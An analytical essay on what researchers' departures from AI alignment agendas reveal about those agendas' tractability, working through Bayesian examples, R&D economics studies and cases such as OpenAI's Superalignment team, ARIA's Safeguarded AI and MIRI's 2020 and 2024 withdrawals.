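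Guenzel and Liu (2024), in *Excess Commitment in R&D*, looked for the same behaviour in more than 10,000 clinical trial projects started by American companies between 1985 and 2019. They measured unexpected delays against the end dates that companies declare in advance for each phase of a trial. A delay one standard deviation longer made a company about 4 percentage points less likely to stop the project afterwards, from an average likelihood of 31%.

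The delayed drugs did not seem to be better than the others. Delays that arose only because trial sites had become busier had a similar effect. The effect was about twice as strong when the same chief executive was in charge at the start and the end of the phase. It was also stronger when more of the chief executive's wealth depended on the share price, perhaps because investors would take a cancellation as a sign of failure. A founder whose donors know him for one idea might similarly worry that they would see abandoning it as failure.

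Abandoning an agenda is harder for a researcher who has nothing else to work on. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, studied 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002. Young companies that had not developed a successful drug were more likely than established ones to advance a candidate from the first phase of trials to the second. Guedj and Scharfstein concluded that the young companies' managers were reluctant to abandon their only viable candidate, while established companies with several drugs in development dropped unpromising ones more readily. By analogy, a researcher who gives up his only agenda probably needed more persuading than a large laboratory that drops one of its ten methods.

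Perignat and Fleming (2022) interviewed 19 scientists from drug companies and universities for *Sunk-Cost Bias and Knowing When to Terminate a Research Project*. One described a doomed project that ran for an extra year because a powerful physician was emotionally invested in it. But some companies gave awards to staff who could show, with clear data, that a project was not worth pursuing. A scientist who stops a project to win such an award isn't acting against his own interest, though the data behind the decision may be excellent. Another company ended its neuroscience projects, however promising they looked, because it was leaving the field.

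### Why stubbornness can strengthen the signal

A founder's reluctance to quit makes a departure more informative if it makes the founder wait for more evidence. In the lie-detector example, each design had a 20% chance of working if the general approach was sound. An impatient founder might give up after three failures, which have a probability of 0.8³, or 51%, if the approach is sound. Those failures should lower an outsider's estimate that it is sound from 30% to 18%. If the founder gives up only after ten failures, the estimate should fall to 4%, and after twenty, to 0.5%.

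These figures assume she knows he left because of the failures. If there was also a 10% chance that he would have left by then for an unrelated reason, and she can't tell why he left, the three estimates become 19%, 8% and 5%. Past a certain point, extra stubbornness hardly strengthens the evidence, because if the agenda is tractable, the most plausible explanation for his departure is that it had nothing to do with the agenda. He also has more time to leave for an unrelated reason if he works through twenty designs first.

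Some reluctant founders just put off acting on what they already know. If procrastination halves d under both hypotheses, from 0.2 to 0.1 and from 0.7 to 0.35, the likelihood ratio in the original example drops from 2.6 to 2.2, and a departure lowers the estimate only to 16%. This is because founders leave out of disappointment less often, so unrelated causes account for a larger share of departures. An outsider should therefore ask what it would have taken to make this founder stop. Economists might call this his stopping threshold, the probability of success below which he prefers his best alternative.

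### If the founder was too optimistic to begin with

Of the people who consider an agenda, those who start it are usually the ones who found it most promising, and some will have found it more promising than the evidence justified. Perignat and Fleming describe scientists in general as having an "unreasonable optimism" about research, which helps them through difficulties but also keeps them on projects that are unlikely to succeed.

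A founder might begin by giving his agenda an 80% chance of success while most informed people give it 30%. A few years later he also gives it 30%, and leaves. How much outsiders should change their own estimate depends on why he changed his mind.

The founder may have learned something. If he built ten lie detectors and all of them failed, Bayes' rule might lower his estimate from 80% to 30%. An outsider who was already at 30% and didn't know about those failures should update on the same evidence and drop to 4%. She would be wrong to stay at 30% on the grounds that the founder now agrees with her.

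But perhaps he built nothing that anyone could learn from, and was drawn in by the idea's beauty until a few years of talking to sceptics changed his mind. In that case, the outsider has learned something about him but almost nothing about the agenda, because she had already taken the sceptics' reasons into account. Her estimate should stay close to 30%.

To an outsider, these two founders look the same. Both were devoted to their agendas, gave them up, and now put the chances of success at about 30%. To tell them apart, the outsider needs to know what happened in between, such as how many designs the team tested or which theorem turned out to be false.

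Excessive optimism also makes a founder easier to disappoint. If he expected to solve the problem in two years, he may leave in the third even though the agenda is doing well by other people's standards. His d is then high even for a tractable agenda, as it is for the weak team in the table, and his departure might lower the estimate only from 30% to 27%. An outsider should therefore check what a founder was enthusiastic about before treating his enthusiasm as a reason for a large update. His departure is less informative if he promised quick results, and more informative if he publicly committed to working on the problem for twenty years.

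His interests may also have changed by the time he explains himself. If he is raising money for a new project, he may benefit from people thinking the old one was hopeless. In Letterie and Swank's model, "bad" from an adviser who would lose 6 if the project went ahead means an average of only −2, compared with −8 from an adviser who would gain 6. His decision to leave may still have gone against his interests at the time, even if his later account does not. When that account is harsher than his earlier conduct suggested, the outsider has some reason to rely on the conduct. A second proponent who leaves after hearing the account adds less than a full likelihood ratio, because the two departures are not independent.

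## What if the researcher left for another reason?

The two-cause formula used a single number, u, for every reason to leave unrelated to tractability. Burnout, a lost grant, a new view of timelines or a better opportunity can be such a reason, but each can also result from how the research is going. Writing down the researcher's decision helps separate these cases.

### The stopping threshold

Let p be the probability that the agenda succeeds in time to be useful, V the value of that success, and W the value of the best thing the researcher could do instead. If he cares only about expected value, he stays while

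p × V > W

and leaves once p drops below W/V, which is his stopping threshold. His departure therefore shows only that p < W/V. It doesn't show which of the three quantities moved.

| What changed | p | V | W | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 10 | 1 | 10% | Stays |
| A better alternative appeared | 20% | 10 | 3 | 30% | Leaves |
| Success became less valuable | 20% | 4 | 1 | 25% | Leaves |
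| The research went badly | 5% | 10 | 1 | 10% | Leaves |

When W rises from 1 to 3, the threshold rises from 10% to 30%. A researcher whose p stayed at 20% now leaves, although he has learned nothing bad about the agenda.

An outsider may still learn something from his departure, because he would have stayed if his p had been 40%. Perhaps she thought beforehand that his p was equally likely to be anywhere between 10% and 50%, an average of 30%. If he leaves after W has risen to 3, she can rule out everything above 30%, and the average falls to 20%. She has learned about a doubt he already had before the better offer. If he had left with V and W unchanged, she would have had to conclude that his p was below 10%.

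A researcher who stays may not be confident either. Paul Christiano returned to ARC in 2026 although he gave it only about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its work obsolete. He thinks success would greatly reduce the risk of AI takeover, so for him V is large and the threshold is low.

### Burnout

Exhaustion makes rest or an easier job worth more to a researcher, so W rises. It has no direct bearing on whether the agenda can work in principle or in time, but it does affect whether this team can make it work, especially if the team has three members and the exhausted one had most of the ideas. His exhaustion is only weak evidence that the team should spend its time on something else, since he may just need to stop working for a while.

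Burnout is common enough that outsiders should expect it to cause some departures. In a recent survey of about 80 people working on AI safety, animal welfare and similar causes, 59% reported burnout and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Respondents chose to take part, so these figures may be too high for the field as a whole. The main cause may be the pressure of high stakes rather than long hours. Someone who believes his work could help prevent a catastrophe can always find a reason not to take the weekend off, and he would feel that pressure as much on a promising agenda as on a hopeless one.

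But three years without progress are more tiring than three years of steady success. If 20% of researchers burn out on tractable agendas and 25% on intractable ones, a founder's burnout has a likelihood ratio of 1.25 for intractability, and an outsider who gave the agenda a 30% chance of being tractable should lower that to 26%. If the figures are 10% and 25%, the ratio is 2.5 and she should lower it to 15%. That is almost the 14% she reached in the original example, where she didn't know why the founder left. Burnout is therefore weak evidence against the agenda only if researchers burn out nearly as often on tractable agendas as on intractable ones.

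If an exhausted researcher returns to the same agenda after a rest, he probably still believed in it. If he moves to a different one, exhaustion may explain when he stopped but not why he switched. It also helps to know who else is exhausted. When people on several agendas in one organisation burn out together, bad management or overwork is the likelier cause. When people working on the same agenda burn out at several unrelated organisations, the agenda itself may be frustrating.

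### Loss of funding or resources

A researcher without a salary or enough computing power may have to stop even if his agenda is good. His own chance of success has dropped sharply, but a well-funded team's chance is the same as before. His departure then supports the claim that his own team could not make the agenda work, but it doesn't bear on whether the agenda could work in principle or in the time available.

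Short-term funding is common in AI safety. Organisers of the field's training programmes expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowship places in 2026, many of them short or part-time. A fellow who stops working on an agenda when the fellowship ends may have had no choice.

But funders also look at results. Suppose a funder renews 80% of grants for tractable agendas and 40% for intractable ones. A refusal is then three times as probable for an intractable agenda (60% against 20%), and it lowers a 30% estimate that the agenda is tractable to about 13%. If the same funder runs out of money and cancels everything, cancellation is equally probable for both kinds of agenda, so the estimate stays at 30%. An outsider should therefore find out what happened to the funder's other grants. If a researcher left only because the funder refused him, she should not count his departure as further evidence.

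The timing of the departure can also help show why the researcher left. Leaving at the end of a budget year, with no recent result, suggests a shortage of money. A departure a month after a failed experiment is more worrying, even if a grant also ended. If the researcher resumes the work as soon as he finds new funding, his estimate of the agenda can't have fallen very far.

### The end of OpenAI's Superalignment team

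OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023. According to *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an episode of Filan's podcast AXRP, the team planned to work out within four years how to build a trustworthy AI system about as good as a person at alignment research, and to use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem. OpenAI publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years.

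The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned within a few days of each other in May 2024. OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its about 25 remaining staff. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leadership over its core priorities until they "reached a breaking point" (Fortune, 2024), and complained that safety had come second to "shiny products". He also said that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

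*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about half a dozen anonymous sources who said the team never received anything close to the promised share. Nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 5% a year for four years or almost nothing until the fourth. Researchers at OpenAI could ask for extra capacity between quarterly budgets, but executives routinely refused the team's requests. One source said the shortage had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

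If these accounts are accurate, the team's end is good evidence that it could not carry out its plan at OpenAI, but hardly evidence that nobody could. Leike's next job supports this reading. Before the end of the month he had joined Anthropic, a rival AI company, to "continue the superalignment mission". Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, remarked that the new role sounded almost identical to the old one.

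An outsider can estimate how much a next job like this should matter. In the original example, the founder had a 0.2 chance of becoming disappointed and leaving if the agenda was tractable, and a 0.08 chance of leaving contented. If it was intractable, the chances were 0.7 and 0.03. Now assume that a disappointed founder has a 10% chance of continuing the same agenda in his next job, and a contented one an 80% chance. The probability that he leaves and continues the agenda elsewhere is then

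- 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.08 × 0.8 = 0.084 if the agenda is tractable
- 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.03 × 0.8 = 0.094 if it is intractable

These are nearly equal, so if he continues it, the outsider's estimate should rise from 14% to 28%, close to where it began. If he takes up something else, the estimate should fall to 12%.

Kahn counted at least six other safety researchers, from different teams, who left OpenAI around the same time as Sutskever and Leike. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had gradually lost trust in the company's leadership. When people who work on different things leave the same employer, their shared reason probably concerns the employer. If people at several companies had stopped trying to automate alignment research that spring, the agenda would have been the more likely explanation.

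The timing doesn't suggest a failed experiment. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model successfully controlled a stronger one. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's shortage of computing power had worsened after November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then had to take him back. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal and never returned to work, so the team lost the one member with enough influence to win arguments about its budget. Another source thought the shortage had existed from the start. On either account, it had more to do with the company's politics and budget than with the team's findings.

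A less charitable reading is that OpenAI's executives, who also knew the work, may have refused the team computing power partly because they expected little from it. After Leike resigned, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach that put more weight on testing models under development than on theories about how to make future ones safe. That is a judgement about what deserves the company's resources, but the executives also had products to sell, and Leike had reasons to blame his employer for his team's difficulties. His choice of job is better evidence than either side's statements, because it committed him to several more years of the same research.

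Outsiders could learn little from the people who kept quiet. At the time, OpenAI's separation agreements allowed it to take back the shares of former employees who criticised it, although Altman said it had never done so. A researcher who had quit over computing power had the same reason to say nothing as one who had lost faith in the agenda.

Work on the agenda has continued after the team ended. In January 2026, in *Alignment is not solved*, Leike described himself as more optimistic about alignment than ever before. AI systems were writing almost all of his team's research code and could carry out many standard experiments with little help. But he also reported that his team had spent much of 2025 on difficult tasks with no clear way of judging the answer, had made little progress, and didn't really know why. Researchers at Anthropic have since studied automated alignment research on problems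 such as deception, where public benchmarks make success easier to measure. This lack of progress in 2025 is a better reason to doubt the agenda than the resignations of 2024 were, although it has received far less attention.

### Changed timelines

Imagine a researcher who gives his agenda a 50% chance of eventual success. He thinks that if it succeeds, there is a 60% chance it will do so before powerful AI arrives, so p is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. Then a new AI model is much more capable than he expected, and he cuts the 60% to 10%. Now p is 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%. With V at 10 and W at 1, his threshold is 10%, so he leaves, even though he still gives the agenda a 50% chance of eventual success.

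His departure, like that of the three mathematicians, supports only the claim that the agenda can't work before powerful AI arrives. MIRI cited timelines when it parted with its agent foundations team in 2024.

The founder knows better than anyone how quickly his research is going, but he may know no more than the outsider about how quickly AI is progressing, since she can read about a new model on the day he does. If she still accepts the 60% estimate, she should ask what changed his mind about AI progress before she changes her mind about the agenda. His departure should affect her more if he has also found that the work will take longer than he had hoped.

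A change in timelines tends to affect many slow agendas at once, so we would expect researchers on unrelated long-term projects to leave at about the same time, soon after a surprising advance in AI, and to move to work that produces results sooner. If a researcher cites short timelines but then begins another ten-year theoretical project, the stated reason doesn't adequately explain the departure.

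Faster AI progress doesn't always count against an agenda's chances. If AI systems can do much of the research, an agenda that once needed fifteen years may need only five. Progress can also make part of an agenda unnecessary. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, has a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which develops mathematical tools for proving that AI systems' work is correct and safe. The programme also planned to pay for a dedicated team to build specialised AI systems that could use those tools, but AI progress made that team unnecessary.

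In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled the competition to choose that team. David Dalrymple, the programme's director, wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that recent AI models had repeatedly exceeded his expectations. He now expected ordinary models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway, so a special team was worth much less than when the programme began. ARIA decided to broaden the mathematical tools instead, and said it believed in the programme's vision as strongly as before.

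In the threshold model, V had fallen for one part of the agenda because somebody else would probably do that part. An outsider who saw only the cancellation might have thought the specialised systems were impossible to build, but Dalrymple's reason was nearly the opposite.

ARIA later cancelled a second round of funding for work on physical systems and turned towards cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that AI progress had falsified one of the programme's hypotheses, that developers might not make the most dangerous AI openly available. The programme had meant to demonstrate a much safer way of giving people access to such systems, which is less useful if they can get the same abilities elsewhere. So ARIA may still believe in mathematical guarantees, but it abandoned one way of using them because an assumption had failed.

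Existing projects in that part of the programme could run to their planned end, and ARIA considered extensions for a few teams that had made exceptional progress. If one of the other teams stops, outsiders won't easily know whether it stopped because of the new strategy or because of its own results.

### Strategic repositioning

People and organisations also change their goals. A founder might decide that he can achieve more in government, or a company might stop funding long-term research. Such decisions support the claim that something else is now a better use of the team's time, but they often support none of the other claims.

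Sometimes a researcher leaves because he thinks the problem has become easier. Adrià Garriga-Alonso told the AI news publication Transformer, for its article *No, alignment isn’t solved*, that he had quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He expected current methods to be enough. A speculative agenda could be just as likely to succeed as before and still not be worth his time, because the value of success (V) had dropped. It would therefore be wrong to count him among the researchers who had despaired of alignment.

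In January 2026 Dalrymple also lowered his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction, from 40–50% to 5–8% even if alignment research makes no further progress. If an agenda's value is proportional to the danger it could remove, a drop from about 45% to about 6.5% divides V by seven. A stopping threshold of a 10% chance of success would then rise to nearly 70%, which few agendas reach. An outsider who still puts the danger at 45% has no reason to adopt the higher threshold, so it can be rational for her to keep funding the work and for a proponent to leave it.

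One reshuffle at an organisation may affect many agendas at once. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research work under a new vice-president as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. A merger on that scale reveals little about any single method the safety staff were using. A company's decision to close one of its ten safety projects and keep the other nine would be more informative, because its managers would have compared them.

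A researcher's destination can again help to identify the cause. If he moves to a competing method with the same purpose, he has probably compared the two and found the old one worse, at least for someone with his skills. If an attractive new post existed before he showed any sign of discontent, W probably rose. Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, to move back to California for family reasons. He called the job his favourite so far and planned to start a new nonprofit for alignment research. This suggests that he would have left for his family however well his research was going.

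### Separating routine departures from unusual ones

Investors have a similar problem. A company's directors and senior staff know things about it that the public doesn't, so their trades in its shares ought to be informative. But they also trade for ordinary reasons, such as investing a bonus they receive every February or paying for a house.

Cohen, Malloy and Pomorski (2012), in *Decoding Inside Information*, recovered the signal in insiders' trades by removing those that seemed habitual. They classed insiders who had traded in the same calendar month for at least three years in a row as routine traders, and the rest as opportunistic. An investor who had copied only the opportunistic traders would have earned 0.82 percentage points a month (about 10% a year) more than the risk of the shares would explain. Copying the routine traders would have earned essentially nothing extra.

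Opportunistic trades also predicted later news about the companies, and the effect was stronger when the insiders traded more. With routine traders, the amount made no difference. An outsider can treat researchers' departures similarly, by first setting aside those that were predictable from a schedule, such as when a doctoral student graduates or a visiting researcher's stay ends. A departure of this kind shouldn't count for more because the researcher is well known.

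The best-informed opportunistic traders tended to be local employees below the top rank. Similarly, outsiders who watch only an agenda's famous founder may miss a more informative pattern among the people who run its experiments.

The comparison has a weakness, because the study covered both purchases and sales, and a departure is more like a sale. Later finance researchers noted that the gap between routine and unusual sales seems to come mostly from shares doing well after the routine ones. Researchers have also had little success finding a large group of sales that reliably predicts poor returns. People have many reasons to sell a share but few reasons to buy one other than expecting it to rise. Similarly, a researcher with several good offers who joins an agenda may give outsiders clearer evidence than one who leaves it.

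Dalrymple's departure as director of Safeguarded AI shows how a routine exit can look like abandonment. He handed the programme to Nora Ammann in early 2026, within months of the cancelled competition and his lower estimate of the danger. But ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) explains that the agency's programme directors typically serve for three years, and he had served almost three. He stayed on as a technical adviser. Ammann had helped to run the programme since before it began, and the contracts for the mathematical tools continued unchanged.

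The fixed term doesn't fully explain his departure, since ARIA can extend an appointment by two years, and a director eager to continue might have sought an extension. An outsider who knew that he had declined one could reasonably lower her estimate of the agenda's tractability a little. Without that knowledge, she should expect most directors to leave at about this point whether or not their programmes are thriving.

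Few alignment researchers have terms this clear, but some say in advance when they expect to know whether their agenda works. When Christiano returned to ARC, he thought if its approach was going to fail, there was a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. If he leaves again during that period, outsiders will have a specific reason to ask whether the approach has failed.

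## What did MIRI's withdrawals in 2020 and 2024 show?

The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) set no such date when they began their most ambitious research in 2017. A year later, none of them expected it to end soon, but in December 2020 they announced that it had "largely failed". In June 2024, MIRI parted ways with its agent foundations team. The two decisions concerned different research and had different causes, though people sometimes treat them as a single decision to give up on alignment.

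MIRI had changed course before. According to a strategy update (MIRI, 2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He then decided he had been completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly tried to build communities of people who cared about the risks of AI, and in 2013 it made agent foundations its focus.

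Malo Bourgon, who became chief executive in 2023, wrote in the same update that MIRI should drop any characteristic belief or strategy that turns out to be wrong. If MIRI does this, its withdrawals are slightly weaker evidence than those of a founder who clings to one idea, because MIRI needs less persuading to leave.

### The research that outsiders couldn't see

Agent foundations deals with questions such as how a system can reason about a world it is part of. A chess program can ignore this question, because it isn't on the board. An AI system acting in the real world is much smaller than the world it has to model, and it may also have to predict or modify itself.

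In *2018 Update*, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares (2018), called the aim of its research "deconfusion", meaning that people should become able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. MIRI's researchers didn't expect the answers to be designs for safe AI. Soares gave the example that he couldn't make sense of adding 8 to infinity at age ten but could at twenty, because mathematicians such as Georg Cantor had already worked out the right concepts. He thought everyone, himself included, was still confused in this way about what it means to aim a powerful AI system at a goal.

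MIRI began exploring new directions in 2017 while continuing its work on agent foundations (MIRI, 2017). The new work grew out of ideas from Soares, Yudkowsky and their colleague Benya Fallenstein, who wanted an alternative to gradient descent, the method developers use to train nearly all modern AI systems. Gradient descent reduces a neural network's errors by changing its internal numbers in many small steps, and it can produce a very capable system that nobody understands. MIRI hoped to find a method that was as widely applicable but produced systems people could understand.

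The researchers tested their ideas by writing software, so MIRI could now use good engineers as well as the unusual kind of mathematician that agent foundations required. Some of the researchers hoped the work might eventually lead to ways of attacking every basic alignment problem. But MIRI kept the technical details private because it feared that some results could speed up the development of dangerous AI, so outsiders couldn't examine its arguments that the work was making progress. Soares acknowledged that the case for progress rested mostly on abstract arguments, with few demonstrations.

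### "Largely failed"

At the end of 2019 MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later, Soares wrote in MIRI (2020) that the project had largely failed, meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He didn't know whether to blame the team's execution, the inherent difficulty of the domain, or flaws in the underlying theory.

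He was more definite that the work was going too slowly, given how soon he thought powerful AI might arrive and how hard he thought alignment was. He argued that researchers in that situation do better to give up and look for a project with a real chance of success. Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory. Some staff left, others tried to rescue the research, and the rest moved to different experiments.

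A lack of money can't have been the reason. MIRI received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy in 2020 and about $2 million from other donors, and its team was the largest it had ever been. The pandemic isn't a convincing explanation either. Many of MIRI's researchers had moved to rural areas together and found the arrangement surprisingly productive. MIRI thought it had given them faster feedback and made them more ready to change direction.

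The leaders also had no better project to move to. They remained pessimistic about most other people's alignment proposals and were still looking for a plan of their own. Soares and Yudkowsky had probably become much less optimistic about the old project's chances, since they left it with little more than the hope of finding another.

It is much harder to say what they had learned. MIRI named no obstacle, whereas Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano published the one they had found in their work on debate, so other researchers could study it. Soares's uncertainty is slight evidence that his team had not ruled out such an alternative to gradient descent. If they had proved that none exists, he would have known that the theory was at fault, and he could have said so without revealing anything dangerous.

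Some evidence suggests that MIRI's way of working contributed. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024), Abram Demski, a former member of the agent foundations team, wrote that secret research lacks the feedback public research gets, and that he thought this slowed it down significantly. Others at MIRI disagreed. If Demski is right, a team that published its results might get further with the same theory.

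### What had MIRI given up?

Some readers thought the 2020 statement was about agent foundations. One of them started a LessWrong discussion by describing MIRI as giving up on its current approach to the subject. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI was scaling back only the research begun in 2017 and was still working on agent foundations. The first writer explained that he had used the term broadly, to mean any research that seeks a basic understanding of agency.

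The mistake was easy to make, because in 2018 Soares had described the new research as a different approach to the same sort of problem. He had also told readers that if agent foundations didn't excite them, the new work probably wouldn't either. But the 2020 update also praised two recent pieces of agent foundations research. In Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, the boundary between an agent and its surroundings depends on how one chooses to describe the situation. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a theory of how to reason when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis one can consider.

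The agent foundations team stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022, although MIRI made no effort to expand it. An outsider who rated the agenda lower in 2020 because they thought its proponents had left was therefore mistaken about the departure.

A similar argument began in 2023, after someone wrote that MIRI had "at least temporarily" given up on carrying out technical research agendas itself. MIRI staff objected that at least two of its technical teams had never stopped. One of them said it was true, more narrowly, that Soares and Yudkowsky saw no agenda promising enough to work on themselves or to make MIRI's overriding priority. He thought "gave up" wrongly implied that MIRI knew what to do and didn't want to do it. He wrote that MIRI didn't know what to do and would have eagerly pursued a good idea.

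The staff were right that this makes a difference. When a researcher is still looking for a good agenda and can't find one, that is evidence about the agendas rather than about him. It is worse news for alignment than if he had lost the will to continue, at least for anyone who trusts his judgement.

Exame's *Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes* (2026), a Brazilian magazine's interview with Soares, still presents his and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as marking the abandonment of the technical route. Yet MIRI (2025) told donors that it still supported a small amount of in-house technical alignment research. In *Gretta Duleba's Shortform*, MIRI's former communications manager wrote in 2026 that MIRI had never stopped this research, and that it would eventually need a technical solution because it didn't want to halt AI research forever.

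### From research to policy

In January 2024 Bourgon announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. He said MIRI had changed its strategy because it had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and more hopeful about persuading the public.

Events in 2023 strongly influenced both changes. GPT-4 impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they had expected. In a poll that autumn, MIRI researchers' forecasts of the time until human-level AI had a median of 9 years and a mean of 14.6 years. The heads of three leading AI companies signed a statement that AI could cause human extinction, and an article by Yudkowsky was the most visited page on *Time* magazine's website for a week. Bourgon still thought policy efforts were very unlikely to succeed,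 but every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to.

Lisa Thiergart, a colleague, recorded her dissent in a footnote. She thought MIRI had a greater advantage in research over the medium and long term, and should redirect that research towards questions such as how to write safety standards. The agent foundations team's experience could be useful for this. She disagreed about how MIRI should spend its time, but didn't claim that agent foundations would solve alignment before powerful AI arrived.

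According to another footnote, Soares and Yudkowsky both held the more radical view that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at all at its present level of intelligence. They wanted people to enhance human intelligence first and leave the problem to their smarter successors. On this view, another thirty years would not make agent foundations a good bet if the researchers were no smarter than today's.

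In June 2024 MIRI announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set the team up, had grown pessimistic that it would get significant results in time. Senior managers had considered changing the team's focus or keeping it as a separately funded group under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided against both. Again, money was not short, as MIRI (2024) expected to end the year with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years.

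One reader found the decision puzzling. A halt in AI development is useful because it gives researchers time, so an organisation campaigning for a halt might be expected to want researchers ready to use that time. A MIRI employee answered that the leadership didn't have enough hope in agent foundations specifically to keep supporting it, although he thought the world was better off with the research than without it. MIRI might well sponsor other alignment research in future. So the leaders doubted the agenda itself as well as the time available for it.

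The researchers still believed in their work. Demski wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" the team, and that arguing about the decision and then looking for work had taken up much of his research time that year. Several people inside and outside MIRI advised him to continue roughly the same research. There was also a reason to separate that was unrelated to tractability. One sympathiser drafted an open letter against the closure, but after talking to the team he concluded that they would be better off raising their own money and setting their own direction than working for managers who had little hope in them.

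### The four claims about tractability

The table shows how strongly each decision supports the different claims it might be evidence for. The 2020 decision was about the research MIRI began in 2017, the January 2024 decision was about technical alignment research in general, and the June 2024 decision was about agent foundations.

| Claim | December 2020 | January 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
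| It cannot work even in principle | Weakly | Hardly at all | Hardly at all |
| It cannot work before powerful AI arrives | Fairly strongly | Moderately | Moderately |
| This team could not make it work | Strongly | Weakly | Weakly |
| Something else is now a better use of the team's time | Weakly | Strongly | Strongly for MIRI, weakly for the researchers |

The 2020 decision is the most informative. A well-funded team that believed in its approach had worked on it for about three years when the people who devised it lost hope. Saying so went against their own interest, since MIRI had raised money and recruited engineers on the strength of this research. But they gave up only one particular attempt to replace gradient descent, so an outsider who had never thought that attempt likely to succeed had little reason to change their view.

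In 2024 the leaders' interests were different. MIRI was asking governments to halt AI development, and its case was stronger if nobody was likely to solve alignment in time. Soares and Yudkowsky probably believed nobody would before they began to campaign for a halt, and that belief may be why they campaigned. But admitting their pessimism no longer went against their interests.

MIRI's leaders also based their 2024 view of timelines largely on public events, so an outsider who disagrees can use her own view. Their opinion on agent foundations deserves more weight, because they had helped create the agenda and had watched the team for years. But the team had followed the research even more closely, and disagreed. An outsider might discount the team members' enthusiasm somewhat because they had careers invested in the research. However, they had to find their own funding after MIRI closed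 the team, so continuing was not the easy choice.

### Does MIRI's failure say much about anyone else's chances?

By 2024 MIRI's leaders thought the alignment field as a whole was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. Paul Christiano had already questioned part of their reasoning in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), a reply to Yudkowsky's long list of reasons to expect disaster. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was confident that alignment is difficult largely because of his experience working on it. But Christiano argued that few people had worked on the problem, and that MIRI would probably fail to make significant progress on most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve.

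Christiano's example was corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or switch it off. MIRI had looked for a coherent mathematical formula for it and found none. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a mature research field could find one, and that MIRI would solve 1 in 20 of the problems such a field can solve. If a mature field could find the formula, MIRI still had a 95% chance of failing. Its failure should therefore lower her estimate only from 50% to about 49%.

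Christiano also thought Yudkowsky often moved too quickly from "this doesn't solve the problem easily" to "this won't solve it". He argued that a fault in one version of a line of work doesn't show that the whole line can't succeed, because later researchers can choose different details and need only one version that works.

A commenter on the January 2024 update added that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried to develop an original approach to alignment, and that many of them started from similar assumptions. Physicists in the late nineteenth century spent decades looking for the ether, the substance they thought carried light waves, because nearly all of them assumed that absolute rest existed. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had many of the key ideas of special relativity but never took the last step, and to everyone else the subject may have looked stuck until Einstein published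 the theory.

Repeated failures are less informative when the researchers share assumptions. Suppose a problem is initially judged 50% likely to be solvable, and 15 people each had a 5% chance of solving it if it is. If their attempts were independent, 15 failures should lower the estimate to 32%. If they shared so many assumptions that their work amounted to only three independent attempts, the estimate should fall only to 46%.

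It is unclear how similar the attempts were. One account divides MIRI's agent foundations work into three periods, with almost complete turnover between them, but concludes that all three groups were aiming at roughly the same thing. The writer thought their aims were similar because agency is a natural subject that people reach independently. A critic could say that MIRI kept hiring people who already agreed with it.

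MIRI's leaders have a good answer to some of this. They had examined other people's proposals as well as their own failures, and thought that most of those proposals avoided the hardest parts of the problem. Christiano agreed that many projects avoided them, and that no existing plan was especially likely to work without major revision. He also pointed out that most researchers choose problems they have some hope of solving, whereas alignment researchers chose theirs because it was important, without anyone having checked that it was soluble.

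The history of science does not always favour optimists either. In 2018 Soares gave the example of Archimedes, who did useful work in what we now call calculus nearly two thousand years before anyone turned it into a method that others could learn. Einstein's example is a reason to think a confused field can recover suddenly, but not that it will do so within a decade.

Christiano and MIRI were partly addressing different questions. Christiano considered whether a large, competent field could solve alignment, while MIRI considered whether the existing field will solve it before powerful AI arrives. If only 15 people are working on original approaches and powerful AI is nine years away, there is reason to be pessimistic about the outcome even if the problem is soluble. Christiano's question is more relevant to a funder who could pay for another 200 researchers.

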